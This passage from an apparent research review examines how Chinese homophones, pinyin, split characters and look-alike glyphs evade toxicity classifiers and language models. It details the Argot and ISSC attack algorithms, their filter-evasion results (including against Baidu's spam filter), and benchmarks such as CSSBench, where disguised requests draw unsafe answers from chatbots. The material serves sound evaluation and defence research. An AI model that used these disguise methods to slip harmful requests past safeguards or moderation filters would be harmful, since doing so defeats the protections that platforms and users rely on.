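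GPT-4o's 0.014 gain from pinyin may be due to chance. The original and homophone versions should have the same pinyin, and the fine-tuned models scored identically on both when given only pinyin. GPT-4o's scores on the two still differed by 0.018 with Chinese instructions and 0.029 with English ones. If its inputs were also identical, repeating the test could change its score by more than the gain from pinyin.

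Guo and colleagues found a clearer benefit on real comments. When they added pinyin without tone marks, GPT-4o missed 125 offensive comments instead of 141, and Qwen2.5-32B missed 105 instead of 119. False alarms rose slightly, from 6 to 9 for GPT-4o and from 37 to 39 for Qwen2.5-32B. But pinyin lowered GPT-4o's score on the undisguised comments in ToxiCloakCN from 0.796 to 0.763. If disguised comments are rare on a platform, adding pinyin to every comment could make detection worse overall.

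### Disguised requests to chatbots

The same spellings can get a chatbot to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. CSSBench tests this with Chinese requests in six areas, such as fraud and privacy, disguised with pinyin, homophones, symbols or invisible characters. It also includes 250 harmless requests that sound suspicious, to catch models that refuse too much. Zhou and colleagues tested ten small models with up to eight billion parameters, and each gave unsafe answers to roughly a third of the disguised requests.

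The disguises increased unsafe answers most in models that were safer to begin with. Averaged over the six areas, Qwen3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from about 22% on plain requests to 35% on disguised ones, while Hunyuan-7B's went from about 38% to 36%. These results combine all types of disguise, so they don't isolate the effect of pinyin or homophones.

*Beyond English and Evasion* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Gao, 2026) presents ChiSafe-PAS, a set of 1,897 prompts that a native speaker wrote by hand. For 1,544 of them, annotators recorded the type of disguise and whether a chatbot should refuse, answer or direct the user to sources of help. One harmless prompt, which a chatbot should answer, uses zhen头 for "pillow", probably out of habit. Zaghouani and colleagues have not yet tested any models on the set.

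### Known disguises and new ones

Larger models detect more disguised insults. Guo and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, and its recall rose from 42% to 52% and then 59%. But the largest version also flagged 15% of harmless comments, against 8% for the smallest, so part of the gain in recall came from flagging more comments in general. Accuracy rose only from 66.8% to 71.8%.

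Larger models could be better both at recognizing common disguises and at working out new ones. A model that has often seen 88 at the end of a conversation can learn that it means "bye-bye" without connecting it to a sound. To work out a new disguise, a model has to retrieve its sound, find other words that sound similar and choose one that fits the sentence. This second skill matters because new variants constantly appear on the Chinese internet, as Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace*.

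The results for different kinds of replacement suggest that the models were better at recognizing familiar disguises than at decoding unfamiliar ones. On comments with letters, which often use well-known abbreviations, Qwen2.5 scored 0.83 in its smallest version and 0.89 in its largest. On comments with characters swapped for other characters, it scored only 0.44 and 0.57. There are far more possible character swaps than common abbreviations, so a model is less likely to have seen any particular swap. But familiarity may not be the whole explanation, because letters also stand out in a Chinese sentence, while 李姐 looks like an ordinary name.

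Asking models to reason step by step increased the number of offensive comments that GPT-4o missed from 141 to 157, and the number that Qwen2.5-72B missed from 104 to 132. In one example, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B both read a disguised insult as a literal remark about a building. GPT-4o mentioned homophones in its written reasoning but concluded that the comment contained no offensive ones. In *PhonoThink*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2025) also report that language models often fail to resolve ambiguities of sound, and propose training them specifically to do so.

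Adding pinyin to the instructions gives the model the sound of the words, which helps test whether it misses toxic comments because it doesn't recognize that sound. The pinyin reduced GPT-4o's misses by only 16, which suggests that most had another cause. The model may have failed to find the intended word, or it may have understood the comment and not considered it offensive. To tell these apart, researchers would have to test each comment in both spellings, ask the model to identify the hidden word, and use replacements too new to appear in its training data.

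None of these studies does all of that, and the large models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025. The results show that size alone was not enough for those models, but they leave open how well the largest current models work out a new homophone.

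## Similar-looking characters and split characters: the Argot attack

A homophone keeps the sound of a word but usually not its shape. In *Argot*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020) added changes that keep the shape and combined them with homophones in a black-box attack that tunes each text to one classifier. In their tests on reviews, the attack succeeded against sentiment classifiers 93.7% to 99.7% of the time. In 2022, Liu and colleagues extended the work to newer classifiers and tested each kind of change separately.

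### Five ways to change a word

Argot divides a text into words, ranks them by deletion and tries five changes on the important ones.

| Change | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Pinyin | 身份 (shēnfèn, "identity") | 省份 (shěngfèn, "province") |
| Glyph | 很 (hěn, "very") | 狠 (hěn, "ruthless") |
| Splitting | 好 (hǎo, "good") | 女子 |
| Shuffling | 计算 (jìsuàn, "calculate") | 算计 (suànjì, "scheme") |
| Synonym | 漂亮 (piàoliang, "pretty") | 美丽 (měilì, "beautiful") |

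Zhang and colleagues adapted shuffling and synonyms from attacks on English and designed the other three for Chinese. The pinyin change covers exact homophones and near-homophones, which exchange the endings *an*, *en* and *in* for *ang*, *eng* and *ing*, or the initials *z*, *c* and *s* for *zh*, *ch* and *sh*. Most people type Chinese by pinyin, so readers see such mistakes often.

The two changes taken from English, synonym replacement and shuffling, differ from the others. A synonym is an ordinary word, not a disguised one, so a classifier that changes its label has misjudged ordinary text. Shuffling can produce a different word, as with 计算 and 算计. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, for which they built a large set of disguised Chinese comments.

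Argot splits a character only if its components stand side by side, as in 好, or if one partly encloses the other, as in 起 (qǐ, "rise"), where the last stroke of 走 runs underneath 己. Chinese text normally runs from left to right, so splitting 好 keeps 女 on the left and 子 on the right, and 女子 looks like a wide 好. In 男 (nán, "man"), 田 sits on top of 力. Splitting it would give 田力, which the reader would have to restack to see the original. Zhang and colleagues left out such layouts because splitting them confuses readers more.

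Even a permitted split can mislead readers. 女子 is also an ordinary word for "woman", so someone who reads that a hotel room is "very 女子" needs the rest of the sentence to work out that it means "very good". Splitting 精 (jīng, "essence") into 米青 is less likely to mislead, since "rice" and "green" don't form a common word. Yang and colleagues had four native speakers rate the readability of their disguised sentences from 1 to 5. Sentences with split characters averaged 3.5, those with similar-looking characters 3.7, and those with homophones 4.2. The team discarded sentences that scored below 3, so these averages are probably too high, but their order suggests that shape-based changes reduce readability more than sound-based ones.

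### How Argot finds a look-alike

To replace a character with a similar-looking one, Argot takes it apart and rebuilds it with one component different. For 很, the procedure would go as follows:

1. Decompose 很 into 彳 and 艮, using a published list of components.
2. Replace each component in turn with every other component on the list. Putting 犭 in place of 彳 gives 狠, 木 gives 根 (gēn, "root"), and 忄 gives 恨 (hèn, "hate").
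3. Delete each component in turn. Without 彳, the character becomes 艮, which exists by itself.
4. Add each component on the list to the original two.
5. Discard every combination that isn't a real character.
6. Score the remaining characters for similarity to 很 and return the one with the highest score.

For a character with *k* components and a list of *R* components, steps 2 to 4 produce *k*(*R* − 1), *k* and *R* combinations respectively, or (*k* + 1)*R* in total. With two components and a list of 500, nearly all of the 1,500 combinations fail step 5. This filter matters because an invented Chinese character has no code point, whereas an attacker on English can write any misspelling.

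杏 (xìng, "apricot") and 呆 (dāi, "dull") both consist of 木 and 口, in opposite vertical order, so a set of components can't distinguish them. In *Simplified Chinese Character Distance Based on Ideographic Description Sequences*, Wang and Keuleers (2024) represent each character as a string that encodes both its components and their arrangement, and measure the distance between two characters by counting the edits that turn one string into the other. Argot instead compares images of the characters.

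For this comparison Zhang and colleagues trained a Siamese network, which runs two inputs through identical copies of one network and measures how far apart the results are. Here the inputs are pictures *I*₁ and *I*₂ of two characters. The shared network *g* has three layers of filters that respond to local patterns in a picture, and each layer is followed by a step that shrinks the result. The output for each picture is a list of numbers, *g*(*I*₁) or *g*(*I*₂). The distance *d* between the two lists is small if the network has found similar patterns in both pictures, and a final step converts *d* into a score between 0 and 1. With a conversion such as

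score = 1 / (1 + e^(2*d* − 4)),

a distance of 0.5 would give 0.95 and a distance of 4 would give 0.02. (The constants 2 and 4 are only for illustration.)

The training data consisted of 16,008 pairs of similar characters from a public collection. Training adjusts the network's weights until such pairs get high scores. The training must also have used dissimilar pairs, since otherwise the network could succeed by giving every pair a high score, but the paper doesn't mention any. It also doesn't report how well the scores match people's judgments of which characters look alike.

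These steps don't involve the classifier under attack. The search always returns the same look-alike for 很, and the classifier's response determines only whether Argot uses it.

### Results on reviews and news

For the untargeted attack, Zhang and colleagues collected 31,659 reviews of hotels, books and electronic products, about half of them positive, and trained two types of neural network classifier on 80% of them. The CNN detects informative short sequences anywhere in the text, while the LSTM processes the text in order and keeps a running summary. Each type had one version that takes single characters as input and one that takes whole words.

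| Classifier | Accuracy before the attack | Success rate | Perturbation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, characters | 89% | 93.73% | 0.14 |
| CNN, words | 90% | 98.31% | 0.09 |
| LSTM, characters | 90% | 99.73% | 0.13 |
| LSTM, words | 90% | 99.05% | 0.09 |

The reviews average about 80 characters, so these perturbation rates mean 7 to 11 changed characters. Giving the attacker access to the classifiers' gradients made little difference. Liu and colleagues report average success rates of 99.1% with gradients and 97.7% without.

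The targeted attack aimed to get news articles on one of five topics classified as another chosen topic. It succeeded in 98.7% of cases on average, at a perturbation rate of 0.12. The articles average about 1,000 characters, so a typical one would contain about 120 changes. The hardest task was making the character-reading CNN label education news as sports; Argot succeeded for 84% of the articles and changed 37% of the characters. Zhang and colleagues suggest that dissimilar topics are harder to confuse than similar ones, such as society and public affairs.

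Pinyin accounted for more of the changes than any other method. The Argot paper attributes this to the large number of similar-sounding substitutes. That doesn't make sound the classifiers' weakest point, since glyph changes alone succeeded 80.1% of the time on the character-level CNN, compared with 70.1% for pinyin changes alone. Combining all five methods raised the rate to 93.7%, so some methods succeeded where others failed.

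The categories also overlap. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the classifier's label for the review 很不错呀 ("very good") changes from positive to negative when 狠 replaces 很. They count this as a glyph change, yet both characters are pronounced hěn. Such overlaps are common because characters that share a sound component tend to look alike. The example also shows that the substitute itself can push the classifier toward the wrong label. 很 doesn't indicate whether a review is favorable, but 狠 ("ruthless") probably appeared more often in negative reviews.

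CNN and LSTM classifiers are now outdated targets, and even the BERT-type models that came next were considerably harder to attack. Against four of these models, Argot's success rate was between 78% and 81%, and it had to change 32% to 39% of the characters. Wang and colleagues found with *SinoGlyphBench* that altered character shapes still cause errors in current large language models, but they did not tune their texts to each model.

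Liu and colleagues also sent 300 altered spam text messages to the content filter of Baidu, a large Chinese internet company, and 30% got through. Argot had not queried Baidu's filter while generating them. Liu and colleagues show one original message that the filter caught, but they don't report how many of the other originals it would have missed anyway.

### A reading test with the answer in view

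To check that people could still read the texts, Zhang and colleagues picked 50 altered texts at random and recruited 25 native speakers, most around 24 years old. The volunteers received each altered text with its original, said whether the altered text was comprehensible, gave it a label, and rated how closely its meaning matched the original's from 0 to 5. Zhang and colleagues reported that 84% considered the texts readable and 91% gave them the original label, with an average rating of 4.6. The 91% must be a share of answers rather than of people, because no whole number out of 25 gives that percentage.

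The first two questions are much easier for volunteers who see the original. Someone who has just read 房间很好 ("the room is very good") knows what 房间狠女子 is supposed to mean, so they can't judge whether it would have made sense on its own, only whether it is recognizable as a version of the original. They can also choose the label without reading the altered text. Only the rating of meaning requires a comparison.

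In a better test, readers would have seen the altered text first and answered the questions before seeing the original, which they needed only for the rating. Other people would also have labeled the unaltered reviews. People sometimes disagree about those too, so some of the 9% of answers with a different label may not be due to the attack. The figures of 84% and 91% are probably upper limits for people who see only the altered text. If 91% of all successful attacks kept their label, the average success rate would fall from 97.7% to about 89%, and probably further if readers saw only the altered text.

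Readers in the Weibo experiment saw only the altered posts and often failed to recover the replaced keywords. The annotators for *SinoGlyphBench* also worked without the originals and did much better, but they decoded one hand-checked character at a time. Argot's texts are not hand-checked and can combine five kinds of change.

The test also gives a single score for all five kinds of change, so it could miss a few unreadable splits among many easy homophones. It dates from 2020, before the tests on BERT-type models, and texts with a third of their characters changed are probably harder to read than those the volunteers saw. Even a text that people understand can take more effort to read. *The role of orthographic and phonological processing during reading Chinese sentences*, an eye-tracking study of wrong characters that look or sound like the right ones, cites earlier evidence that misspelled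 words disrupt normal reading.

### Adding sound or shape to the classifier

Argot exploits sound and shape, so an obvious defense is to give the classifier information about both. Zhang and colleagues tested the two separately, combining the usual vectors with vectors for either pinyin or character shape. Liu and colleagues later explained that these tests targeted the character-reading CNN and that Argot used only the kind of change each defense was meant to stop.

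| Added information | Change used in the attack | Success rate without it | Success rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinyin | Pinyin | 70.1% | 65.4% |
| Shape | Glyph | 80.1% | 77.7% |

The reductions are only 4.7 and 2.4 percentage points, even though each defense was tested against the attack it suited best. One likely reason is that the wrong character's vector is still part of the input. When 狠 replaces 很, the pinyin vector stays the same but the character vector changes, and the classifier can base its decision on either. If it was trained only on correctly written reviews, training would probably have done little to make it favor the pinyin, because in those reviews the character determines the sound in nearly every case. Near-homophones also change the pinyin, as with *shen* and *sheng*.

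### One code for sound and shape

Argot chooses a substitute for either its sound or its shape. *Adaptive Immune-based Sound-Shape Code Substitution for Adversarial Chinese Text Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents ISSC, an attack that looks for substitutes that match the original character in both. ISSC describes each character with an eleven-position code taken from research on Chinese spelling correction. Four positions record the character's pronunciation, including its tone. The other seven record its layout, the shapes at its four corners (with one extra digit) and its number of strokes.

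For example, 骛 (wù, "gallop") and 鹜 (wù, "duck") have these codes:

| Character | Sound | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| 骛 | 5J04 | 218127C |
| 鹜 | 5J04 | 218127E |

The last position gives the stroke count, with C for 12 and E for 14. To compare two characters, ISSC finds the longest run of symbols that their codes share, separately for sound and shape. For 骛 and 鹜, the run is four out of four for sound and six out of seven for shape. The measure is crude, since a mismatch in the middle of a code shortens the longest run more than one at the end. If the two characters differed in the fourth position of the shape code instead of the seventh, their longest run there would be three. According to the paper, Argot's substitutes for 骛 were 凳 (dèng, "stool") for its shape and 物 (wù, "object") for its sound.

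ISSC also replaces Argot's search. A ranking made at the start can become outdated, because each change affects how much the remaining words matter. ISSC therefore drops the ranking and works on 40 altered versions of the text at once, each of which begins with one randomly chosen word replaced. It gives each version *X* the score

*S*(*X*) = 1 − *P*(original label | *X*) − 0.5 × *ρ*(*X*),

where *P* is the classifier's confidence and *ρ* is the share of the 40 versions that differ from *X* in at most three words. The last term favors variety. A version that has brought the confidence down to 0.3 but resembles all the others scores 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. One that has reached only 0.4 but resembles a quarter of them scores 0.6 − 0.125 = 0.475, so it ranks higher and the search is less likely to get stuck on one set of changes.

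In each round, the program makes five copies of every version in the better half, usually replaces another word in each copy, and keeps the best. In the worse half, each word has a 50% chance of changing to its form in the best version so far. The program stops when the best version flips the label, or after 30 rounds. The method's terms come from immunology. A version is called an "antibody", and copying from the best one is called "vaccination". Removing the vaccination step lowered success rates in three tests by about one percentage point or less, but increased the number of queries by roughly a third.

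Wang and colleagues compared ISSC with five other attacks on five Chinese datasets and six types of classifier, including CNNs, LSTMs and BERT. The closest competitors were Argot and the attack from *Expanding Scope*, in which Liu, Cai and Qi (2023) adapted English methods to Chinese. These are the averages:

| Attack | Success rate | Characters changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argot | 94.7% | 14.9% | 221 |
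| *Expanding Scope* | 95.0% | 17.9% | 164 |
| ISSC | 97.3% | 12.3% | 3,707 |

ISSC's success rate was two to three percentage points higher than each competitor's, and it changed fewer characters, but it used about 17 times as many queries as Argot. The comparison doesn't show how well Argot would do with 3,707 queries. The rate of change also differed greatly between datasets, which the average doesn't show. On short product reviews, ISSC altered between 23% and 33% of the characters.

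The improvement seems to come mostly from the search rather than the sound-shape code. Wang and colleagues first tested the code with a simple deletion ranking against BERT on two datasets. This attack succeeded 88% of the time and changed 22% to 23% of the characters. Argot did slightly better on the same datasets, with success rates of 89% and 90% and about 19% of the characters changed. When the code was combined with the new search, the success rates rose to 94% and 96%, and the share of characters changed fell to about 14% and 13%.

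The code may still produce text that is easier to read. In a weather report, Argot replaced 象 (xiàng) in 气象台 ("weather observatory") with 豚 (tún, "piglet"), which shares some of its shape but not its sound. ISSC replaced 气 (qì) with 乞 (qǐ, "beg"), which resembles it in both shape and sound. But Wang and colleagues measured quality with language models and reported no test with readers. One measure, BERTScore, compares the vectors that a model assigns to the two texts. It can give a low score to a substitute that a person would hardly notice, or a high score to one that would confuse people.

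They also found a defense that worked much better than Argot's added vectors. They retrained BERT on short product reviews plus 500 reviews altered by ISSC, about a tenth as many as the originals. This cut ISSC's success rate from 97% to 61% and Argot's from 96% to 52%. The drop for Argot is more encouraging because the retraining data included none of Argot's texts.

Finally, Wang and colleagues manually tested GPT-4 on news texts that the attacks had altered to fool BERT, using 100 texts from each attack. GPT-4 mislabeled 20 of ISSC's texts, 17 of Argot's and 16 from *Expanding Scope*, differences too small to rank the attacks. The paper doesn't report GPT-4's results on the original texts, so it is unclear how many of these errors the changes caused. GPT-4 could easily have disagreed with some of the original texts' labels, because the dataset has separate topics for politics in mainland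 China and politics in Hong Kong and Macau, and it labels the weather report as mainland politics.

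## Altered character shapes against language models: SinoGlyphBench

Argot tuned its altered texts to small classifiers, each trained for one task. Two newer benchmarks test general-purpose language models on texts altered in advance. CNTP (2025) compares eight ways of altering toxic Chinese comments. SinoGlyphBench (September 2026) focuses on character shapes and tests newer models.

### Eight disguises in CNTP

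Yang and colleagues started with 2,533 toxic comments from ToxiCN, the dataset used to build ToxiCloakCN. GPT-4o-mini picked out the toxic words in each comment, and a program then disguised those words in eight ways, changing 28% of the characters on average. After the team discarded the least readable results, 20,087 disguised comments remained.

Nine language models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, then classified each comment as toxic or not. The table shows the average share of toxic comments that the nine models detected when given instructions in Chinese. The readability scores are the native speakers' average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

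| Change | Harmless example | Caught | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 86.2% | |
| Traditional character | 乐 → 樂 (lè, "happy") | 89.7% | 4.5 |
| Full pinyin | 大人 → da ren ("grown-up") | 79.4% | 4.4 |
| Shuffling | 上海 (Shanghai) → 海上 | 77.5% | 3.8 |
| Emoji | 腿 (tuǐ, "leg") → 🦵 | 73.6% | 3.9 |
| Splitting | 树 (shù, "tree") → 木又寸 | 69.4% | 3.5 |
| Look-alike | 池 (chí, "pond") → 也 | 69.3% | 3.7 |
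| Pinyin initials | 生日 (shēngrì, "birthday") → sr | 56.5% | 3.5 |
| Homophone | 理解 (lǐjiě, "understand") → 李姐 | 51.3% | 4.2 |

Homophones hid more toxic comments than any other method and were still fairly easy to read. Splits and look-alikes each lowered the detection rate by about 17 percentage points. The homophones in ToxiCloakCN had a much smaller effect, probably because, unlike those in CNTP, they didn't target the toxic words.

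Traditional characters, the standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong, made detection slightly better. GPT-4o's rate rose from 81% to 94%. The models were presumably trained on plenty of text in both scripts, and the mixture of the two may also help them detect the attack.

The individual detection rates depend heavily on the instructions. Switching from Chinese to English instructions only slightly lowered GPT-4o's rate on undisguised comments, to 77%, but cut its average on disguised comments from 73% to 44%. A longer Chinese prompt with more examples of ordinary toxic and harmless comments cut GPT-4o-mini's rate on look-alikes from 62% to 35%. The ranking of the disguises is more reliable, since homophones came last or nearly last for every model with instructions in either language.

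### Correct verdicts from misread text

Yang and colleagues tried three ways to improve GPT-4o-mini. They put ten worked examples in its prompt, fine-tuned it on as few as ten examples, or had it work through three steps. In the three-step version, the model first considers whether the comment might be toxic, then looks for disguises and restores the original words, and finally judges the restored text. Native speakers also checked whether the model had understood the disguised words. These are the results for split characters:

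| Method | Toxic comments caught | Harmless comments flagged | Disguise misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 59.0% | 2.7% | |
| Ten examples in the prompt | 87.1% | 4.0% | 73.3% |
| Fine-tuning on ten examples | 98.1% | 30.6% | 74.1% |
| Three steps | 97.3% | 3.2% | 47.8% |

The fine-tuned model caught nearly all the toxic comments but also flagged almost a third of the harmless ones, including one that used emoji to praise someone for running five kilometers a day. It seems to have learned to treat odd spelling as a sign of toxicity. The paper doesn't report how many of the ten training examples were harmless. If few or none were, the model could have learned to answer "toxic" by default.

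When the prompt included examples, GPT-4o-mini gave some correct verdicts for the wrong reason. In one comment, it misread 犭侯, a split form of 猴 (hóu, "monkey"), as 狗 (gǒu, "dog"). The verdict was still right because the comment was insulting either way, but a similar misreading could easily change the verdict on another comment.

The last column is probably based on only about 25 to 30 answers per method, since 74.1% is 20 out of 27, so the difference between 73% and 74% isn't meaningful. The false-alarm rates are more reliable because they are based on 2,696 harmless comments. The three-step prompt looks like a real improvement, but it lists splitting, pinyin initials and emoji, the same disguises used in this test. It might help less with disguises that are not listed.

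### Matched pairs in SinoGlyphBench

Wang and colleagues (not the team behind ISSC) compared each text with altered versions to find out which part of a text matters most. They took 980 texts from three earlier collections, including CNTP and PCR-ToxiCN (by Guo and colleagues), and gave each one of four labels. "Hostile" texts attack a social group, "abusive" texts attack an individual or an unnamed target, "benign" texts do neither, and "context-dependent" texts are too unclear to classify.

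They also marked the words that decide each label, which they call semantic anchors. A program then altered characters in these anchors, in the rest of the text, or in both. It used either splitting (力口 for 加) or cross-script substitution (カロ for 加).

Suppose the text is 明天比赛加油 ("good luck in tomorrow's match") and the decisive word is 加油 (jiāyóu, "good luck"). Splitting could produce these versions:

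| Characters altered | Text |
|---|---|
| None | 明天比赛加油 |
| Decisive word | 明天比赛力口油 |
| Rest of the text | 日月天比赛加油 |
| Both | 日月天比赛力口油 |

A long text with a single decisive word has many more alterable characters outside that word than inside it, which would distort the comparison. Wang and colleagues therefore selected a strict panel of 157 texts in which the decisive words and the rest of the text have the same number of alterable characters and are similar in length.

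Some of the "original" texts aren't in normal spelling. Those from PCR-ToxiCN, for example, already contain users' homophones, so for these texts the benchmark measures the effect of adding a second disguise.

### Lost decisions and changed labels

Twelve models produced 176,916 paired evaluations, each comparing a model's answers to the original and altered versions of one text under the same conditions. Because of the alterations, the share of harmful texts that the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of other texts that they wrongly flagged rose by 4.7 points. Accuracy on the four labels fell by 5.0 points.

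The drop in accuracy understates how many answers changed, because some wrong answers became right. Wang and colleagues therefore also report conditional accuracy:

conditional accuracy = texts right in both versions / texts right in the original version.

Across all the tests, the models labeled about 50 of every 100 original texts correctly. After the alteration, they still labeled about 38 of those 50 correctly, along with about 7 of the 50 they had originally mislabeled. Accuracy therefore fell only 5 points, from 50% to 45%, although the models lost 12 of their 50 correct labels. Conditional accuracy, the share of originally correct labels that stayed correct, was about 38/50, or 76% (75.7% before rounding).

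| Characters altered | Correct decisions kept | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive words | 77.3% | 4.4 |
| Rest of the text | 81.6% | 2.1 |
| Both | 68.3% | 8.5 |

The models lost 22.7% of their correct decisions when only the decisive words changed, and 18.4% when those words were intact. Changing the decisive words did more damage than changing the rest even after an adjustment for the share of characters changed, but hiding them can't explain most of the loss.

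Some of the label changes may be due to chance. Wang and colleagues don't report the natural baseline, which is how often a model changes its label when given the same original text twice. The answers that became right also suggest chance, since a disguise shouldn't normally make a text easier to label. The models may also treat strange writing as suspicious. Changing only the rest of the text raised false alarms by 4.8 points, nearly as much as changing the decisive words (5.1 points).

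Before giving a label, each model had to copy the visible text and write out the intended message. About 45% of the answers to altered texts had the right label, but only 30% were right at all three steps, so about a third of the correct labels followed a faulty copy or reconstruction. This resembles the result for CNTP, but a faulty copy doesn't necessarily mean that the model misunderstood the text. A model that copies 力口 as 加, for example, has failed to transcribe the text literally because it recognized the intended character.

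### Text input and image input

Ten of the twelve models also accept images, so Wang and colleagues showed them pictures of the same texts. A picture might help because it preserves a character's shape, which code points don't. The table shows the average share of correct decisions that these models kept on the strict panel, with and without a warning that the text might be disguised.

| Input | Warning | Splitting | Cross-script |
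|---|---|---|---|
| Text | No | 82.6% | 76.1% |
| Text | Yes | 83.4% | 77.6% |
| Image | No | 78.1% | 80.7% |
| Image | Yes | 79.6% | 81.7% |

Without the warning, switching from text to images raised the rate for cross-script substitution by almost 5 points and lowered the rate for splitting by about as much.

The likely reason is that the two disguises hide different things. As text, カロ reaches the model as two unrelated katakana characters. In a picture, they look nearly the same as the Chinese components 力 and 口, so the model can use the resemblance that human readers rely on. A picture of 力口 adds less because the text version already contained the right components, and the model still has to join them into 加.

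A model can also misread the components when the text is presented as an image. In one test, GPT-5.5 received an image in which 体验 (tǐyàn, "experience") appeared as 亻本马佥. It read the first component as the digit 1 and the last as 金, and reconstructed the word as 本来 (běnlái, "originally"). Text input would at least have given it the correct components.

Other experiments support parts of this explanation. *TASE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave language models text-based puzzles about the structure of characters and words. OpenAI's o3 scored 85% on splitting and combining components but only 49% on restoring characters that had been replaced by look-alikes. People scored 98% and 86%. These scores are averages across Chinese, English and Korean, so they support the pattern for Chinese only loosely.

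Reassembling characters in pictures was much harder for models. In *Visible Yet Unreadable*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) cut up the characters of 100 four-character Chinese idioms and fused parts of different characters into new shapes. Ten native speakers identified all the idioms, while models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 got at most about 5% exactly right, even when the prompt explained how the characters had been altered. These fused shapes are stranger than 力口, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, but the experiment shows that a model can fail to reassemble a character even when every stroke is visible.

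### Why a warning adds so little

The warning in SinoGlyphBench raised the share of decisions kept by only about one point. The ordinary instructions already included much of the same guidance, namely that the text might be noisy, malformed or in mixed scripts, and that the model should recover the intended message before giving a label. The warning added that the changes might be deliberate and listed common disguises, but it couldn't specify which character 力口 stood for.

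This may also explain why Yang and colleagues' three-step prompt helped GPT-4o-mini so much more. Their original prompt didn't mention disguises, so there was more room for improvement. A platform whose current instructions don't mention them either might therefore gain more than one point from a warning.

The average also hides large changes in both directions. When cross-script substitution altered the whole text, the warning raised GPT-5.5's rate from 67% to 77%. When splitting altered only the decisive words, the warning lowered the rate from 94% to 83%. Each rate is based on about 110 texts that the model had labeled correctly in their original form, so each change amounts to only about a dozen texts.

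The two Intern models, from a Chinese developer, benefited more consistently from the warning. With the whole text altered, it raised their average from 67% to 78% for splitting and from 55% to 63% for cross-script substitution. Adding worked examples to the warning, such as 咐 written as 口亻寸, roughly halved these gains. The examples may have drawn attention to the wrong patterns, but with two models and 157 texts, the difference could also be due to chance.

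### What people recovered and how they labeled it

The main evidence that people can still read the disguised characters is that two annotators recovered 99.13% of them. They recovered 99.08% of the splits and 100% of the cross-script forms. Together, these three rates imply that only about 30 of the 572 forms were cross-script. There is therefore much less evidence that people can read cross-script forms, which were harder than splits for models to read as text.

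In a second study, two annotators compared 200 pairs of altered texts. They preferred the cross-script version in 148 pairs and the split version in 20. A preference counted even if only one annotator expressed it, as long as the other didn't choose the other version. Neither study tested whether readers of a fully altered text would give it the same label as the original.

People often disagreed about the labels even without the alterations. Wang and colleagues measured agreement between two annotators with Cohen's kappa:

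κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of texts on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa was 0.333 for all 980 texts. If chance alone would produce 40% agreement, this corresponds to 60% actual agreement. On 100 texts that annotators reviewed more fully, kappa was 0.462. They agreed much better on which words were decisive, with an overlap score of 0.884 out of 1.

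The team settled the disagreements by review, but borderline texts remained borderline even with a single final label. The models gave the chosen label to 89% of the original benign texts, 51% of hostile texts, 30% of abusive ones and 6% of context-dependent ones. Some of the answers counted as errors are probably defensible readings.

Comparing two versions of the same text reduces this problem because a disputed label affects both. The figures for missed harmful texts are also more reliable than those for four-way accuracy, since confusing "hostile" with "abusive" doesn't count as a miss. The false-alarm figures are less reliable because the scoring treats context-dependent texts as harmless, so a model that flags one is marked wrong.

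### Large differences between models

The best model did much better than the average. When every available character in the strict panel was split, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview kept 98% of its correct decisions on text input, while GPT-5.5 kept 83% and Intern-S1-Pro 52%. For cross-script substitution, the figures were 92%, 67% and 43%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models they tested remain brittle, which is fair for most of them but not for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on split text. Its result is also strong evidence that the altered texts still contain enough information to recover the message.

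SinoGlyphBench tested twelve models but does not cover the newest flagships. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranks as the three strongest models overall, are missing. Claude Opus 5.5 is also missing, as are the Chinese models Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, which Artificial Analysis (2026) lists among the leading open-weight models. The benchmark provides little evidence about Anthropic's strongest models, because the only Claude models tested were the smaller Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, which kept 64% and 63% of their correct decisions when splitting altered the whole text.

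## Chinese word segmentation as the point of failure

Chinese is written without spaces, so a classifier that works with words depends on a segmenter, a program that divides the text into words. Altering one character removes whatever evidence the classifier drew from it. It can also lead the segmenter to divide a whole phrase differently, which changes how the classifier reads the unaltered characters nearby.

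### How a segmenter chooses boundaries

The simplest segmenters go through a sentence from left to right and take the longest dictionary word at each point. Wu Jun (2006), on Google's Chinese-language blog, gave 上海大学城书店 as an example of how this fails. The correct division is 上海 / 大学城 / 书店 ("Shanghai / university town / bookshop"), but the longest match at the start is 上海大学 ("Shanghai University"), which leaves 城 ("town") by itself. Wu writes that around 1990 Guo Jin of Tsinghua University cut the error rate to about a tenth of its previous level by choosing the most probable division of the sentence instead.

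The open-source segmenter jieba, which Argot uses, also chooses by probability. It first finds every dictionary word in the sentence. In 研究生命起源 ("study the origin of life"), these include 研究 ("study"), 研究生 ("graduate student"), 生命 ("life") and 起源 ("origin"). With those four words and the six single characters, there are ten ways to divide the string. The score of each is the product of its words' probabilities, which come from how often each word occurs:

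score = *P*(*w*₁) × *P*(*w*₂) × … × *P*(*w*ₖ).

A long sentence has far too many divisions to score one by one, so jieba uses dynamic programming. It works out the best score *B*(*i*) for the part of the sentence from position *i* onward, and reuses it for every division that passes through that position:

*B*(*i*) = the largest value of *P*(*w*) × *B*(*i* + length of *w*), over all words *w* that start at *i*.

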